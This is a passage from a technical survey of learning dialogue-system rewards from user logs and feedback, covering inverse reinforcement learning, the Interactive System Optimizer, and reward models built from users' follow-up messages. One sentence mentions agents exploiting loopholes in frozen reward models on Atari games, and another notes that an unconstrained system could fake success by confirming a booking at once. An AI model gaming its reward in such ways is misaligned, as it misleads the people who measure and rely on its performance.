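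Preferring simple explanations doesn't let the observer rule out a planner that ignores the reward, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Suppose a user rephrases her request whenever the list contains no hotel near the station. She might want nothing and just have this habit. She might get a reward of 1 for every action she takes and 0 for any other, and look only one step ahead. Or she might get a reward of −1 for every action she takes and always choose the worst one available. Each of these explanations can be written as a program little longer than a description of her behaviour, which any correct explanation must contain anyway.

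A believable explanation, for example that she wants a short walk but tends to overlook the distance filter, also has to specify how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect it to take a longer program, though they argue for this but don't prove it. The result also requires a reasonable programming language, since a language could be designed to make any chosen explanation short. Even if a sensible explanation were the shortest, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward would give another of about the same length, in this case the user with a reward of −0.85.

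A system that guesses the wrong reward can fall far short of the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about unreliable rewards, which shows that for any policy a system adopts, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

Leike and colleagues also object that IRL assumes people act to get what they want directly, even when this is a poor way to show a machine what that is. Someone who wants coffee every morning at eight can say so in one sentence, instead of making coffee at eight for several days while the machine watches. The objection applies strongly to dialogue, where most of what users do is talk. Saying "Somewhere cheap near the station" brings the user closer to a booking, but it also states two preferences. A method that records only the type of action, such as "gives constraints", discards the preferences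 themselves.

### Experiments and assumptions that narrow it down

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Amin and Singh (2016) set aside rewards that differ only by an added constant or a positive multiplier, because these don't change which behaviour is best. (An added constant does matter when conversations can vary in length.)

Other ambiguities arise because the observer has seen too few situations. If every cheap hotel in a log is also near the station, users who book one may care about price, distance or both. The developer can test this by showing some users cheap hotels far from the station. According to Leike and colleagues, Amin and colleagues proved in 2017 that an observer can identify a fully rational person's reward by designing a series of such tasks for her. Evans and colleagues relaxed the assumption of full rationality by modelling particular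 biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferring them together with the person's preferences.

No experiment can distinguish a user with reward $r$ and consistency $\beta$ from one with reward $-r$ and consistency $-\beta$, because $\beta$ and the reward affect every prediction only through their product. To choose between them, the developer has to assume that people usually act in their own interests. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*, and don't think that needing one makes the problem hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must already share such assumptions.

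For hotel bookings, assuming that $\beta$ is positive seems safe, but assuming that users' errors are random, as in the maximum-entropy model, is riskier. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Suppose the hotel list opens with a £400 suite, and users then book more rooms at £150 because these now seem cheap. A model with only random errors would underestimate how much users care about price, and more bookings made under the same influence would reinforce the mistake.

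### Every reaction as a choice

Another reply is to use several kinds of evidence at once. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each kind as a choice from a set of options:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $c$ is what the person did, $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of options she had, and $\psi$ maps each option to machine behaviour that the reward function can score. When an annotator compares two replies, $\mathcal{C}$ contains those two replies. When someone demonstrates a task, $\mathcal{C}$ contains every possible way of doing the task. When someone switches a robot off, $\mathcal{C}$ contains switching the robot off and letting it continue, and $\psi$ maps these to the robot standing still and the robot finishing what it was doing.

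The formula has the same exponential form as the taxi model, but Jeon and colleagues justify it differently. They assume that a person settles for a good enough choice, so her average reward falls short of the best possible by a fixed amount. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average reward has the exponential form, and a larger shortfall means a smaller $\beta$.

This approach makes some reactions more informative than a literal reading would. When a user writes "not next to the motorway", her choice of words implies that she still wants a hotel, because otherwise she could have written "never mind". Read literally, her instruction could also be satisfied by showing no hotels. A thumbs-down can also depend on what the user expected. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, and therefore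 interpret a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected. Two users could have the same conversation with the hotel assistant, and only the one who had expected more would give a thumbs-down.

If the pieces of evidence are independent once the reward is known, the developer can multiply their probabilities and look for a reward that explains them all. In Jeon and colleagues' tests, demonstrations were the most useful evidence when little was known about the reward, and comparisons became more useful later for refining it.

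The weak point is the set of options, because nobody observes what a user considered doing. In the hotel example, the set contained two options, continuing and leaving. Now suppose the list shows ten hotels, and the developer counts opening each of them as a separate option with the same reward. The 70% who continue are then spread over ten options at 7% each, and the reward for opening a hotel becomes

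$$\ln\frac{0.07}{0.30} \approx -1.46$$

With the same log and the same $\beta$, the model now assigns a higher reward to leaving than to opening any given hotel. Neither way of counting is obviously right. The developer knows how many hotels were on the screen, but not how many the user read or whether she had a rival site open in another tab. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the options can lead to a worse reward, and that a machine with a wrong model of people may do more harm by adapting to them than by following a handwritten reward.

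### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons have some of the same problems, since the Bradley-Terry model is this formula with two options. They don't determine the scale or sign of the reward, and when the excerpts are of equal length, they also can't detect a constant added to the reward at every turn. The sign is undetermined because an annotator who always picked the worse of two replies would produce the same data as a careful annotator with the opposite preferences.

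A single comparison also contains less information than a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths to the goal and prefers the one around the rug, her answer rules out rewards under which walking on the rug is good, but gives no information about the goal. If she demonstrates the path around the rug instead, she also rules out rewards under which reaching the goal is bad, because she could have gone elsewhere. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) describes the small amount of information per answer as an important limitation of comparisons. He still considers them more reliable for robots, because IRL needs nearly optimal demonstrations, which people rarely give.

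For dialogue, the main advantage of comparisons is that their assumptions are safer. The developer knows which two options the annotator saw and told the annotator to choose the better one, so it is reasonable to assume that the annotator tried to. The user who continued after the list of hotels had no such instruction, and she may have continued for another reason, such as being unable to find the back button.

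### Copying the operator

None of this matters much if the aim is only to do as well as the person observed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a machine can come close to an expert's performance, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even if it never finds that reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the reason is simple. Suppose a human booking agent averages 1.2 clarifying questions and 0.9 bookings per conversation. An assistant with the same averages earns

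$$1.2\,\theta_1 + 0.9\,\theta_2$$

exactly as the human does, whatever the weights are. This guarantee covers only the features that the developer measured. If the human also earns reward for being polite and nobody counts politeness, the assistant can match both averages and still be rude.

Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019), in *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, used IRL in this way to train a dialogue system. Their data were about 10,500 conversations between people, some covering several tasks, such as finding a hotel and then a restaurant. One person played a user with an assigned goal, and another played the system. The researchers treated the person playing the system as the expert.

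Their method trains a policy and a reward estimator $f$ together. In each round, the policy talks to a simulated user. The estimator then looks at pairs of a state and an action, and training raises its scores for pairs from the human conversations and lowers its scores for pairs from the policy's conversations:

$$J_f = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[f(s,a)]$$

If human operators ask for dates more often than the policy does in some situation, the score for asking rises until the policy asks as often as they do. Ziebart and colleagues used the same rule to adjust the weight on left turns, but with 22 counts instead of a neural network. The policy then trains on the reward $f(s,a) - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy rarely takes. It is about 4.6 for an action with a probability of 1%, and 0.1 for one with a probability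 of 90%. Because many different replies can be equally good, the bonus is there to keep the policy from settling on a single way of handling each situation.

Takanobu and colleagues compared this learned reward with the usual hand-written one, which gave 80 points for success, −40 for failure and −1 per turn. Both policies used the same learning algorithm and talked to a simulated user that followed hand-written rules. Success again meant meeting all the user's constraints and providing everything requested. The policy with the learned reward succeeded 86.5% of the time, and the one with the hand-written reward 59.1%. When the researchers withheld the learned reward until the end of each conversation, success was 76.4%, so rewarding individual turns accounts for about ten percentage points of the difference. Even without access to the user's goal, the learned reward gave successful conversations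 an average return of 11 and the rest an average of −72.

The human conversations in the test data had a success rate of only 75.0%, lower than the policy's, even though the humans were better at making bookings that met the user's constraints. Takanobu and colleagues suspect that people playing users sometimes forgot to ask for some of the information their instructions told them to request, which a simulated user doesn't forget.

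The advantage also almost disappeared with a different simulated user, a neural network trained on conversations. Success fell to 19.7% with the learned reward and 18.3% with the hand-written one. The researchers blame the simulator, which often responded unreasonably, but the drop shows how much the main result depends on the rule-based simulator. Crowd workers who read pairs of conversations judged the policy with the learned reward more successful in 59 of 100 cases and less successful in 10. However, those conversations were with the rule-based simulator, and no real user talked to the system.

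A policy that copies human operators also copies their omissions. If no operator ever asked whether anything else mattered, and the policy tried asking, the question would appear only in the policy's conversations. Training would then lower the score the estimator gives the question, and the user with the job interview would get the noisy room again. Leike and colleagues note that imitators that surpass people usually do so by being faster or more consistent.

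### The user as the agent

The alternative is to treat the user as the agent and look for the user's reward. Li and colleagues' method, the Interactive System Optimizer, does this and then changes the system to increase that reward. A few of the dialogue systems that Kwan and colleagues review model both speakers as agents so that the two can train by talking to each other, but this isn't the same as finding out what real users want.

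The guarantee for copying doesn't help a developer improve the service. A program that browses hotels just as customers do might be useful as a simulated user, but to improve the service, the developer has to change what users encounter and predict whether they will be better off in situations that the log doesn't contain. Ambiguities that an imitator can ignore affect this decision. If continuing after the list is worth 0.85, the assistant should probably show the list to more people, but if it is worth −0.85, the assistant should stop showing it. The log is equally consistent with both values, and only the assumption that users act in their own interests favours the first.

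A dialogue log contains only choices that the system offered at the time. If a hotel assistant never mentioned noise, a reward inferred from its bookings could not show how much users would have given up for a quiet room.

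## Improving a system from unlabelled user logs

The company that runs a system can change what it offers users and collect a new log of their choices. The Interactive System Optimizer (ISO), by Li and colleagues, repeats this cycle and uses the reward inferred from each log to decide the next change. They tested it only in simulations, without real users or real dialogue.

Li and colleagues contrast ISO with the reward modelling of Christiano and colleagues and of Leike and colleagues, which needs judgements that users rarely give. They also note that a robot's designers can't change the physical world it works in, whereas a hotel assistant's designers decide how it responds to every message and can keep changing the assistant until users do well with it.

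### Why users continue, and what they have in common

*Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-driven Objectives* (Li, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes this work as a chapter, lists seven assumptions. Three are that the system exists to give users more value for less effort, is already of some use and can improve gradually, and has some steps that users can't skip. The other four are that users have a reason to continue if they are getting some value, roughly share one notion of utility, try to maximise it, and don't have to rate anything, because their actions contain signs of satisfaction or frustration.

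In dialogue, people often continue because the system has failed. Suppose the hotel assistant replies "Sorry, I didn't understand", after which 90% of users rephrase and 10% leave. Under the simple model, continuing has a value of 0.85 after the hotel list but $\ln(0.9/0.1) \approx 2.2$ after the apology, so the apology would look like the better reply. ISO considers whole paths, so it can attribute the rephrasing to the room that the user hopes to book. But this requires the log to show her reaching something she wanted, and the end of a conversation is often ambiguous. A user who closes the window to phone a hotel on the list leaves the same log as one who gives up. In an earlier version of the proposal, *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-Driven Objectives*, Li, Grotov and colleagues (2018) say that users stop when they are either satisfied or frustrated.

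The assumption that users maximise their utility allows for some random error. Li and colleagues call such behaviour approximately rational and cite behavioural economics research that supports it. But even a perfectly rational user won't ask for a noise filter she doesn't know about, and the inference will treat her silence as indifference. New users probably share many such gaps, so a larger log wouldn't average them out. Li writes elsewhere in the thesis that logs of real interactions are most likely noisy and suboptimal.

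The assumption that all users share one utility is probably the least realistic one for a service with many customers. Suppose 60% of users want the list of hotels at once and 40% want to be asked about their needs first. Each reply is worth 1 to the people who want it and 0 to the others. A system with a single reward function would learn to show everyone the list, for an average reward of 0.6. A system that could tell the groups apart would average 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding information about the user to the state, but did not test this.

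### From a log to a new system

In ISO, a state is whatever the system is showing the user, and an action is what she does next. The transition distribution $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the system responds with $s'$ when she takes action $a$ in state $s$. Designers can change $T$, and they want

$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; \max_\pi \; V_T^\pi$$

where $V_T^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of a user who follows policy $\pi$ on a system that responds according to $T$. In words, they want the system on which a user who acts as well as possible would be best off. One round of the search has five steps:

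1. Infer a reward for each state from the log, for example by the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes.
2. Use reinforcement learning to compute how a user with that reward would behave on the current system.
3. Swap the roles, so that the system becomes the agent and this predicted user becomes its environment.
4. Use reinforcement learning again to find the responses that earn the most inferred reward.
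5. Release the new system, let users adapt to it, and collect a new log.

The swap in the third step needs no new information. Writing a plus sign for the system's side of the problem,

$$s_t^+ = (s_t, a_t), \qquad a_t^+ = s_{t+1}, \qquad T^+(s_{t+1}^+ \mid s_t^+, a_t^+) = \pi(a_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$$

The system's state pairs what it was showing with what the user did. Its action is what to show next, and the user's policy determines what happens after that. The reward stays the same, $r^+(s_t^+) = r(s_t)$, so the system receives whatever reward the user is thought to receive.

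Suppose a user asks for a cheap room near the station, and the current assistant shows a list 70% of the time and asks for her dates 30% of the time. The first step infers a reward of 0.2 for seeing the list, 0 for being asked a question and 1 for a confirmed booking. The second step estimates that users book after 40% of lists and 80% of questions, and otherwise leave. With a discount factor of 0.9, the list is worth $0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.56$ and the question $0 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. Because the question is worth more, ISO would make the assistant always ask for dates, raising the expected value from about 0.61 to 0.72. The next log would show how users react.

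In each round, the developer uses real user behaviour only once, to infer the reward. The developer then uses that reward both as the system's goal and to predict what users will do. If the inferred reward is wrong, the system may pursue the wrong goal and also rely on a prediction that users will cooperate. The developer can notice the error in the new log, but only by interpreting the log correctly when next inferring the reward.

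The second limit is that ISO depends on designers to restrict which responses the assistant can give. If the assistant could respond to any message with any state, the best policy would be to confirm a booking as soon as the user says hello. Li and colleagues rule this out by relying on the steps that users can't skip. Someone who knows how hotel bookings work would have to write down those steps, although they present ISO as a method that needs no knowledge of the domain.

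### Sixty-four states and four actions

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues simulated systems with 64 states and four user actions. A random quarter of the states gave the user a reward of 1 and the rest gave 0. Each action could lead only to a fixed set of 32, 8 or 2 next states, and ISO could change the probabilities within that set. The researchers created 40 random systems and ran each for roughly 100 rounds, with 15,000 trajectories of 30 to 40 steps per round.

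They compared logs with and without scores. In the scored condition, every trajectory came with its exact discounted total of true reward. In the unscored condition, ISO saw only states and actions. Some unscored logs came entirely from users who acted optimally. In others, 20% or 60% of the trajectories came from adversarial users, who always chose the action that an optimal user would be least likely to choose. The values below are averages for a user who acts optimally on the system:

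| Possible next states per action | At the start | With scores | Without scores, optimal users | Without scores, 60% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.50 | 4.21 | 2.45 | 1.92 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.21 | 4.04 | 3.41 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.71 |

All of these improvements over the starting value are statistically significant. Li and colleagues also report them as percentages, but these are ratios of the final value to the starting value. They report 281% for the rise from 1.50 to 4.21, which is an increase of 181%, and 164% for unscored logs from optimal users, which is an increase of 63%.

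With 32 possible next states, ISO without scores achieved only 35% of the improvement it made with them, even though every user acted optimally. With 8 next states it achieved 92%, and with 2 it achieved 81%. According to the researchers, more connections allow more possible trajectories, which makes the reward harder to infer.

The scored condition uses exact scores rather than users' ratings, so its result is an upper bound. Each trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its visits to each state, with the true rewards as the weights, so ordinary regression on the 15,000 scores recovers all 64 unknown rewards exactly. The gap between 4.21 and 2.45 is therefore the most that scores could have added in this simulation, and realistic ratings might have added much less.

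User mistakes mattered surprisingly little. With 32 next states, a log with 20% adversarial trajectories gave a final value of 2.52, slightly higher than the 2.45 from purely optimal users, probably by chance. With 8 next states, ISO still reached 3.83 when users failed to take the best action 60% of the time. However, the table shows how well an optimal user would do on each final system, not how well the users who produced the log would do. In the last column, most of those users were choosing the actions that suited them least.

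The experiment also doesn't test whether users continue because they are getting value. Rewards were never negative, the actions only moved users from one state to another, and trajectories lasted 30 to 40 steps on both good and bad systems. Nobody left in frustration or stayed because the system had misunderstood. Everyone on a given system had the same true reward, so there were no groups of users with different wishes.

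The number of rounds would also be a practical obstacle. In a real service, each round means releasing a new version and then collecting data, and 100 rounds of 15,000 trajectories would take 1.5 million conversations. A company could stop early, since the largest gains came in the first few rounds. But the simulated users adapted fully to each new version before producing the next log, and real customers might take weeks to adapt. Li and colleagues recommend gradual changes because people find dramatic ones hard to understand.

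### The 2018 version

The first version of the experiment gave the system more freedom. Li and colleagues used a grid of 36 states in 2018 and let the system move a user from any state to any other. They averaged over 100 random reward functions and ran 200 rounds with 10,000 trajectories each. The starting value was 1.78. With scores, ISO reached 4.21 whatever the users did. Without scores, it reached 3.95 when users acted optimally and 3.36 when 40% of trajectories were adversarial. When all of them were adversarial, the value fell to 1.66, so the system ended up worse than it had started. (The percentages in this version are true increases.)

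These results make the explanation based on connections less certain. Each action on the grid could lead to any of 36 states, slightly more than the 32 that caused serious problems in the 2020 simulation, but ISO without scores still achieved 89% of the improvement it made with them. The two simulations also differ in the number of states, the length of trajectories and the number of rounds, and neither paper isolates the cause of the different results. A developer therefore can't predict from the number of possible replies how much improvement would be lost without ratings.

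The two versions also differ on how many adversarial users ISO can tolerate. In 2018, Li and colleagues found that, after the first round, the system got worse if more than about 50% of users were adversarial, and they concluded that most users have to behave optimally. This is expected, since a log with mostly reversed choices should suggest a reversed reward. In 2020, however, ISO improved the system in every setting with 60% adversarial users. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the 2020 figures come after many more rounds.

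The 2018 version included an argument, omitted from the 2020 version, that ISO always converges to a single optimum. Value iteration, a standard algorithm for solving decision problems, repeatedly updates its estimates of how good each state is, and each update brings them closer to the correct values. Li and colleagues argued that alternating between two such procedures, one for the user and one for the system, must also converge. But they treated the reward as fixed, whereas ISO infers a new reward in every round from a log that its own changes have shaped.

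Both versions report that as the system improves, users follow increasingly similar paths and the inferred reward gets less accurate from round to round. This makes convergence to the right answer less likely. If the hotel assistant began sending everyone to the same three hotels, for example, new logs would not show whether users would have preferred a fourth. The developer could keep some older logs or occasionally vary the replies at random, although some users would then get worse recommendations.

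### Neural networks in place of tables

A real conversation has too many possible states to list in a table, so Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with neural networks for the user, the system and the reward. Each state was a list of 50 numbers, and the user had ten possible actions. The researchers inferred the reward with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which is similar to the method Takanobu and colleagues applied to human operators. Each of three rounds used 20,000 trajectories, and the researchers repeated the experiment with five random starting systems. A KL penalty, like the one used to train language models, kept the new system's responses close to the old one's.

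The first test used the true reward and the true user policy to check that swapping the roles in ISO works. It worked, and a weaker penalty allowed larger improvements. The second test replaced the true reward with the inferred one, and the third also replaced the true user policy with an inferred one. Only the third test resembles a developer's situation, because a developer knows neither the true reward nor the true user policy. The system still improved in that test, which suggests that one log can supply both a goal and a usable model of the user.

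But the true reward in these tests was easy to increase. It was the average of the squares of the 50 numbers, so a system could raise it by producing numbers further from zero, whatever the user did. When the researchers used a randomly initialised neural network as the true reward instead, ISO with inferred rewards improved the system much less, and in some runs the system got worse after the first round. Li and colleagues suggest that random preferences are hard to infer, especially from behaviour on a system that also responds at random, and that neither is likely in practice. Real users do have more consistent preferences than a random network, but the average of 50 squares is no more realistic as a model of what someone wants, for example from a hotel.

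Scale is another obstacle. After the swap, the system's possible actions are all the states it could show, which for a chatbot means every reply it could write. Li and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may not cope with so many actions. They also expect adversarial training to struggle with complex real behaviour, and say inferring a reliable reward would take many high-quality interactions.

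### What Li tried on dialogue

The later chapters of the thesis apply learned rewards to dialogue, but they do not run ISO on users' logs. For task-oriented systems, Li learned the reward from conversations between people, as Takanobu and colleagues did. This is closer to copying a good operator than to learning what customers want, and such conversations are expensive to collect.

In one chapter, Li first trained a reward function to tell human dialogues from generated ones, then froze it and used it to train the policy with a simulated user. Freezing the reward function let him use a wider range of learning algorithms and avoided some of the instability of training both together. He reports high task success rates, but a simulated user may not expose the kind of loopholes that agents found in frozen reward models on Atari games.

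In another chapter, Li tests whether the learned reward was worth the extra work by comparing the method of Takanobu and colleagues with simpler systems that learned to imitate the human operators. Crowdworkers read pairs of dialogues for 100 user goals and chose the one with the better user experience. They preferred an imitation system without a learned reward or simulated user in 50 cases and the system with the learned reward in 44, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third system completed more tasks than the one with the learned reward, but workers preferred it in only 39 cases, compared with 51 for the learned-reward system. Li attributes this to unnecessary information in the third system's replies.

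The effectiveness of the learned reward also depended heavily on the amount of data. With 40% of the human dialogues, it raised the success rate of a policy first trained by imitation from roughly 60% to roughly 70%. With only 10% of the dialogues, it lowered the rate from 31% to 21%, because the reward function had been trained on too few good conversations to recognise one.

Li concludes that only deployment with real users will show how well such methods work in practice. As a next step, he suggests offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on an existing log without further interaction. A developer would then not need a simulated user, but would also have no new logs that could reveal ISO's mistakes.

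## Reading feedback from users' follow-up messages

A user's next message in a chat may show what she thought of the previous reply. After seeing a list of hotels, she might write that the third one is in the wrong town, ask again in different words, or say thank you. A click log would show that she left the list, but not why. If software can recognise such reactions, developers can get feedback on replies without asking users for it.

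Researchers usually call feedback in follow-up messages implicit, although "that's wrong" is as direct a judgement as a thumbs-down. Users correct the assistant to get a better answer rather than to rate the last one, so they have little reason to write anything when the answer was good.

### Corrections, complaints and thanks

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), by Shachar Don-Yehiya, Leshem Choshen and Omri Abend, is the source of a widely used list of five reactions, four of them negative. After the hotel assistant shows its list, they might look like this:

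| Reaction | Example |
|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Cheap hotels close to Cambridge station, please." |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "The third one is in Ely. I need Cambridge." |
| Pointing out an error without correcting it | "That's not right." |
| Asking for something the reply left out | "Which of these have parking?" |
| Praise or thanks | "Great, that's what I wanted." |

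Estimates of how often people react in these ways vary widely. The three researchers found 101 cases in 300 conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, including 34 from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats. In the WildChat conversations, 165 of 179 labelled messages (92%) contained feedback. But in *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection, and it classified 17% as negative, 1% as positive and 82% as neutral.

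Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback, whereas Peng and colleagues told their model to treat a follow-up question as neutral unless it clearly expressed approval or disapproval. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, because in a sample that Peng and colleagues checked by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous reply. The sample of 34 conversations is also small, and nearly half of its messages came from the fifth turn or later, where corrections accumulate. Both groups agree that praise is rare.

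Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label the feedback in their 109 conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. The researchers agreed with one another well, though not perfectly, on what counted as feedback.

### Are complaints worth training on?

An early chatbot, described in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019) by Braden Hancock and colleagues, avoided some of this guesswork by asking users for feedback. It estimated the user's satisfaction after each reply and asked for feedback if the estimate fell below 0.5. The user's answer became a training example, from which the chatbot learned to predict the feedback it was about to receive, alongside its main task of holding a conversation. The restaurant service similarly asked callers about success only when it was uncertain,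 but the chatbot's users answered in their own words.

Liu and colleagues tested whether unsolicited feedback is good enough to train on. They first used KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely without needing pairs of replies to compare. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to prompts where the user had complained about the original reply, sometimes showing it the complaint, and trained smaller models to imitate the new replies. The results below are for one of those models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat. MT-Bench contains 80 short test questions, and WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users.

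| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original replies with users' reactions (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New replies to random prompts | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New replies to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of the complaints helped on the short questions but hurt on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the actual requests less closely. Concentrating on prompts where the old system had failed didn't help on WildBench either, since random prompts worked at least as well.

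Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that such feedback is too noisy to use. They blame the automated judges that decide which reply is better. To get cases with a known right answer, they had a model insert errors into good replies, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user. Another model then revised each reply, with or without a simulated user's correction. The larger of the two revising models fixed 95.6% of the errors with the correction and 86.3% without it. Even telling the model only that something was wrong raised the rate by about 3 points, and by about 10 for a smaller model.

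They then looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. When a strong language model was asked to pick the better of the two revisions, it chose the fixed one just 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. Judges tended to miss errors that a model of similar ability couldn't fix unaided, and changes in style swayed them. If automated judges miss what users notice, then benchmarks scored by such judges, including both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, may understate the value of users' corrections.

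The evidence from real complaints is weaker. There, feedback raised the rate of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. But "fixed" meant that the revision addressed the complaint, and a model that has read the complaint has an advantage on that test. The automated verdicts also agreed only slightly with a human check. More importantly, all these experiments concern revising the reply the user complained about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, where one user's complaint changes the replies others get, but did not test this.

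### WildReward: a score from 1 to 4

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a reward model. They started with a newer release of WildChat, which has 4.8 million conversations, and kept only those in English or Chinese that could be understood without images, outside documents or tools. They also dropped very short exchanges and conversations longer than 20 turns. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, then sorted the user's reaction to each reply into five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement ("Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?") and clear satisfaction.

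Because praise is so rare, the team relabelled a neutral message as positive if the same user had reacted positively to a similar topic within two turns. This added about 12,300 examples. The evidence for this step is thin, since the team checked only 20 examples and found the relabelling justified in 18. The team also removed the 572 complaints about justified refusals that the software found. Finally, they discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left 186,000 labelled replies.

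Some of these labels come from gpt-oss-120b rather than from users. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the model to assess the reply itself, and to record a good one as positive engagement and a poor one as a rejection. Peng and colleagues don't report how often it did so. Based on their figures, roughly 29% of the final dataset is positive, compared with about 6% of the non-neutral messages in their first sample. Some of that increase comes from the new category for engagement and some from the relabelling, but some may come from the model's own assessments.

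The labels are grades, not comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model doesn't apply. Ordinary regression would treat the step from rejection to correction as equal in size to the step from engagement to satisfaction, which nobody has established. Peng and colleagues used *ordinal regression*, which relies only on the order of the grades. With $y$ running from 1 (rejection) to 4 (satisfaction), the reward model answers three yes-or-no questions about a reply: is its grade above 1, above 2, above 3? Training minimises

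$$-\sum_{k=1}^{3} \Big[ \mathbb{1}_{y>k} \ln P(y>k) + (1-\mathbb{1}_{y>k}) \ln\big(1-P(y>k)\big) \Big]$$

Suppose the three probabilities for a list of hotels are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. If the user corrects an error, the true grade is 2, so the right answers are yes, no and no, and the loss is $-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6 - \ln 0.9 = 0.72$. If she is engaged (3), the loss is 1.13, and if she is delighted (4), it is 3.32. The further the grade lies above the prediction, the more it costs. The reward is then

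$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

which gives $1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.4$. This is the expected grade, and it does count every step as one point. So the assumption of equal steps, absent from the training, returns when the developer uses the reward.

These grades are on the same scale for every prompt, unlike scores learned from comparing replies to the same prompt. On 948 held-out replies to different prompts, the new reward model was much better than conventional ones at scoring well-received replies above badly received ones. However, the test labels came from the same kind of pipeline as the training data, and the team removed complaints that reflected personal taste.

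Results were mixed on standard tests, which ask a reward model to pick the better of several replies. The 8-billion-parameter version came first in two of seven columns of results. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply may look more polished, against 62.8% for the best rival, and it led narrowly on a test of factual correctness. On RewardBench it scored 86.0%, well behind the leader's 95.1%, and it ranked in the middle at predicting human preferences. Peng and colleagues attribute its being less swayed by polish to users who complain about long, wrong answers. That is plausible, but they built their model on Qwen3, which is newer than the language models behind its rivals, and they did not train a comparison-based model on Qwen3.

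The effect of user diversity is easier to interpret because the comparison was controlled. It used pairs of datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many different users as the other. Reward models trained on data from more users did consistently better. A person who contributes a hundred reactions brings the same habits and topics to all of them, so one reaction from each of a hundred people probably provides more information. User logs have this advantage over the feedback from InstructGPT's 40 contractors.

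The team also used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, Llama wrote eight replies, and direct preference optimization treated the highest-scoring one as if a person had preferred it to the lowest-scoring one. The team tested the trained model on six benchmarks, but not with users. Training raised the average score from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model supplied the scores. With replies written only once, before training started, the average barely rose, to 58.6.

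### Hindsight in place of a reward model

A language model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turn this ability into a training signal without any reward model, labels or new replies. Suppose the hotel assistant opens with "Fantastic choice!" and the user answers "Just the list, please." The method takes the reply the assistant has already written and computes the probability of each token, meaning each word or piece of a word, twice. One calculation uses the conversation as it stood. The other adds the user's later message to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as a guide. The signal for token $y_i$ is

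$$A_i = \ln \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ the user's later message and $y_{<i}$ the part of the reply before the token. If "Fantastic" had a probability of 0.6 and falls to 0.1 once the complaint is in the prompt, its signal is $\ln(1/6)$, about −1.8, and training makes it less likely. A token that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 gets about +0.9. A thumbs-down would have condemned the entire reply, including the list of hotels that the user wanted.

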